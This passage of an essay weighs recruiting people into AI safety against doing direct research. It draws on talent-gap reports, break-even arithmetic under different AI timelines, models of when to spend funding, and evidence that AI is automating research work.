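The shortage and the surplus can both be real because they concern different people. Topaz and colleagues (2026) report in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified candidates. Vacancies for programme managers, recruiters and other generalists may draw hundreds of applications, but zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. By their count, about twenty fellowships train researchers, while seven train around 300 people a year for all other work. They were announcing a new programme for generalists, so they had a reason to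 stress the gap, but the summit's respondents also ranked research low.

Organisations don't have enough supervisors to hire the surplus. MATS alone uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. An early critic of AI safety student groups argued that fewer than 1% of their members would ever get a job in the field, and noted that Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had received about a hundred applications for each position. Someone replied that the job advertisements listed hardly any firm requirements, so the ratio was a poor guide to a qualified person's chances. That is a fair answer to the 1% figure, but it also implies that most applicants were not ready for the job.

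Even a recruit who would otherwise have done nothing may add little if they take somebody else's place. In 2026, MATS put another 63 applicants on a waiting list, and at least one group of mentors had ranked each of them as worth taking. If your recruit gets the last place, the field gains only the difference between your recruit and the first person on that list. This difference may be small, and MATS isn't good at predicting it. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in fellows' later ratings. Scores on a coding test helped applicants get in but did not predict how well mentors thought they performed.

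An outstanding recruit still adds a lot, and so does one who can manage others, because a good manager creates places for people already waiting to enter the field. Experience also matters. *AI safety is maturing* describes a discussion whose participants thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, but that the judgement and outside contacts needed for senior roles take years or decades to acquire.

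Yet experienced people who want to join can struggle to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had made. Someone who runs a career course was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the course had plenty of accomplished professionals looking for such work. An introduction to the right employer may help them more than persuasion would. Students are poorly placed to provide one, since they can most easily recruit other students, and the field already turns away most of those who apply.

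## How the arrival of advanced AI changes the calculation

Wage assumed the recruit would have 38 years to make up for the two you spend recruiting. In AI safety the recruit may have far fewer, because much of the work has to produce results before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over if its goals are wrong. People in the field call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines".

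Tomasik makes his exception for advanced AI because the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human at most tasks, might lock in certain values permanently. Activism would then matter a great deal before AGI and hardly at all afterwards, and a movement's support when AGI arrives would be what counts. If AGI arrives in the fifth period of his example series, a movement that started one period earlier would have 24 members instead of 14, a gain of 71%. The gain is only 9% if AGI arrives in the eighth period, and there is none if it arrives later.

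The value of research, unlike that of support, depends on what people have finished by the time AGI arrives. Someone who joins a month before then adds one more supporter but almost no research.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes two years to recruit someone and three more to train them, after which they do research as good as yours until the deadline. This ignores anyone they might recruit in turn. If the deadline is T years away, the recruit contributes T − 5 years of work, and you give up two years of your own.

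| Years until the deadline | Recruit's years of work | Share lost by starting a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 33% |
| 15 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 25 | 4% |

Recruiting does as much good as working directly if advanced AI is seven years away. If it is closer, working directly does more good, and the recruiting claim fails. But the timing claim gets stronger as advanced AI approaches, because each year of delay removes a larger share of the work the recruit would have done. If you think advanced AI is eight years away, recruiting is worthwhile now but will only break even next year.

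The break-even point comes later for weaker recruits. It moves from seven years to nine if the recruit's work is worth half as much as yours, and to 21 if it is worth an eighth as much.

### Ord's case for building first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord weighed one reason to delay work on existential risks against four reasons to start early. The reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was greater, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

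Other reasons favour working early. Correcting a wrong course saves more effort the sooner it happens, and skills or better-run organisations are useful for longer if you acquire them early. Early growth increases the labour available later. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, as when builders add storeys to a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this last reason because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough.

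Ord thought early work on growth or course setting (finding a better direction) could plausibly be worth ten times as much as later work, while the reverse could be true of specific research. In a survey of experts at the time, the median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Those dates put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into growth, self-improvement and course setting over the next decade, and more into specific research after that. He made exceptions for early research that would win academic credibility or keep a movement from becoming too abstract.

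That decade ended in 2024. Nearsightedness has also become less of a problem, because researchers can now run experiments on powerful AI systems whose design they could only guess at in 2014. So even if Ord was right then, his reasoning now supports direct work more strongly. One reader who returned to the essay in 2026 thought the movement had still grown too little and had several times taken talent and money away from projects that were growing well.

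### Spending money before the deadline

Donors face a similar choice. Nate Soares preferred $10 million immediately to $20 million in five years. His first reason, given in MIRI's *Why Now Matters* (2015), was that some very large funders might soon enter the field. The US National Science Foundation seemed ready to fund AI safety research, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had already received money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

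Tomasik objects that future funding is not in itself a reason to hurry. If $20 million is coming anyway, giving $1 million now does about as much good as giving it later, unless the early gift attracts more money or changes the field's direction. He also finds Soares's discount of 15% a year too steep for altruism in general. Subtracting the 5% a donor could earn by investing still leaves 10% a year, which would make a dollar given in 2000 worth 17 dollars given in 2030.

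Soares was right that more funders would come. Now that many organisations have more trouble finding experienced people than money, his argument for early donations is weaker than it was in 2015.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the choice mathematically. Each year, a single funder divides its money among research, influence over AI development, and savings. The chance that AGI goes well rises with research and influence along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most at intermediate levels. The model finds the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, allowing for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

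They concluded that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year during the 2020s, whereas the AI safety community was spending at most 3%. If safety is hard to achieve, the best rate is about 35% a year with a median arrival date of 2030, but only about 5% with a median of 2050. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated the value of correcting a mistaken forecast. By the model's measure of success, a funder nearly certain of medium timelines would gain 40% by switching to short ones, and a funder switching in the other direction would gain 20%.

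These results depend on guesses about the inputs and on the assumption that the returns to spending diminish in the same way every year. The model supports spending sooner when the deadline is near, but because it combines trained researchers and technical knowledge into a single stock of "research", it doesn't show whether the money should go to training people or to research itself.

### Is it too late to recruit students?

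In 2022, recruiters were already discussing whether they had missed their chance. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined a new local group that spends two years developing good programmes, two expanding them and five running them. Its members then spend five years becoming capable researchers and another five doing research. This adds up to nineteen years, so Leong urged people who might be good at building the movement to start soon.

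Thomas Woodside replied that if timelines were short, the critical period was already over. Woodside expected that recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all if AGI were five years away, and that it might have "almost run its course" if AGI were ten years away. Woodside did not apply this to outreach to policymakers, technology executives and established researchers, who could act much sooner.

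Leong's nineteen years is the time a new group needs to reach its full potential, but the group's first results would come much earlier. A student who joined in the third year could be a capable researcher by the eighth, and existing groups are already past the first few years. Another commenter had the impression that many leading safety researchers did good work almost immediately, or after about a year. If training takes one year instead of three, the break-even point in the worked example falls from seven years to five.

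By 2025, some organisers of university groups were giving advice based on short timelines. One argued that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI could do 99% of remote jobs, so groups should prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could do useful work within two or three years. The organiser recommended small, selective programmes and suggested that technical students who needed longer consider policy, which requires less prior learning. The organiser also advised those running groups to protect their time if they did valuable research themselves, because organisers' own careers had often been the groups' most valuable result.

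Someone who had started an AI safety club at college agreed, and regretted much of the time the club took from building skills and doing direct work. They believed their direct work had since done significantly more good than their recruiting. Another reader questioned the preference for graduate students, because people with little experience had produced some of the field's best work and undergraduates often looked more promising over two years.

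The 2025 advice relied partly on a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whose median date for the automation of remote jobs was 2027. He gave it a 38% chance of happening in 2025 or 2026. Those two years are nearly over, and a student whom a group turned away in early 2025 for being three years from useful work would now be little more than one year away. The organiser allowed for such an error, and advised groups to train successors because it is much harder to restart a defunct group than to hand over an active one.

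An organiser at another university estimated that early research experience can save a beginner about a year, but that it still takes at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. The organiser thought this made sense if AI was five or more years away, but admitted they might be biased because they gave short timelines a much lower probability than most other organisers did.

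### Which timelines to plan for

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares them by "leverage", meaning how much an effort can achieve in each scenario, leaving aside how likely that scenario is. For preventing an AI takeover, it concludes that leverage is probably highest if full automation is two to ten years away, with direct work doing best at the shorter end of that range and funding at the longer end.

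A future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, according to two estimates from Forethought. One reason is that a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only if you could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30% to 50% more in that scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it takes time to find good uses for very large sums.

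Forethought also expects outreach to school and university students to be worth much less if the date is 2027. It says effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Growth at those rates would make the movement two to six times larger between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other funders would probably also do more by 2035, so each extra recruit might be less necessary. Forethought describes its note as rough and says that repeating the estimates on another day could easily change which timeline comes out best.

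In March 2026, Ord argued that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% chance of arrival between three and a hundred years after he wrote. He gave it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an impact keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This figure doesn't account for the present neglect of AI safety, which makes direct work now more valuable and which Ord thinks can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

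The 80% figure suits a book better than a recruit, whose value also depends on how long they can work before AI arrives. A recruit who needs five years before starting work has an 80% chance of starting in time, but if AI arrives at Ord's median date, they will have only about seven years to work, compared with the 38 that Wage assumed. That is still more than the two years you spent recruiting them.

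One reader agreed with much of Ord's argument but thought most people should focus on short timelines. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. This milestone differs from Ord's and may come earlier, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. The reader also argued that work matters more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem, the risks will be greater, and it is easier to plan for a world like the present one.

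Suppose that in the worked example the deadline is equally likely to be four or fifteen years away. Recruiting produces no work under the four-year deadline and ten years of work under the fifteen-year deadline, for an average of five. Direct work produces two years in either case. If a year of work is equally valuable under both deadlines, recruiting is better. Direct work is better only if a year of work is more than four times as valuable under the four-year deadline. People who agree on the probabilities can therefore still disagree about recruiting, because they may disagree about how much more valuable work is when the deadline is short.

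Another argument for planning around short timelines is that if advanced AI turns out to be far away, there will still be time for slower projects. Community building is an exception, because it cannot be rushed at the end. Suppose each round of recruiting and training takes five years and doubles the number of trained people. A group that starts with one trained person will have eight after fifteen years, but only four if it waits five years to begin. Extra money in the final year cannot replace the missing round, because newcomers would still need time to learn and experienced people to supervise them.

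### When AI does the research

AI may also do much of the work the field is recruiting people to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

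The same technology may be bringing the deadline closer. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

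If all progress towards a deadline that once looked fifteen years away doubled in speed, the deadline would arrive in seven and a half years. The recruit in the worked example would then contribute two and a half years of work instead of ten, only half a year more than the two you gave up. Better AI tools would make both of you more productive. They would help the recruit more, because the recruit's working years come later, when the tools are better, but only until AI can do the work without the recruit.

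Forethought points out that AI workers could be much easier to hire than people, because once an AI system can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it can afford without searching for candidates. This reverses Hurford's argument for spending on recruitment as early as possible, since money saved now might later buy far more labour than it could recruit today. But saving works only if there is a period in which AI can do the research and people can still control it. Forethought thinks such a period is more likely if AI research is automated later and progress after that is slower.

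Until then, AI may make some people more valuable. Suppose agents do 46% of a researcher's work and the researcher spends no time checking it. The researcher could then complete about 1.85 times as much, because only 54% of the work still takes their time. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length, and real work needs checking, so the actual gain could be much smaller. But the work left to the researcher is likely to include choosing the right problem and noticing when a plausible result is wrong. Safety research may depend on such judgement more than most AI research does, because many of its questions have no clear answer to test an AI system against.

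This favours recruits who already have good judgement over those who would begin with tasks that take a few hours. But beginners often learn from such tasks, so a field that gives them all to AI could run short of experienced people if transformative AI takes longer than expected. Experienced recruits also need less training. Recruiting someone who needs only six months to learn about AI safety breaks even at four and a half years instead of seven, and sooner if persuading them takes less than two years.
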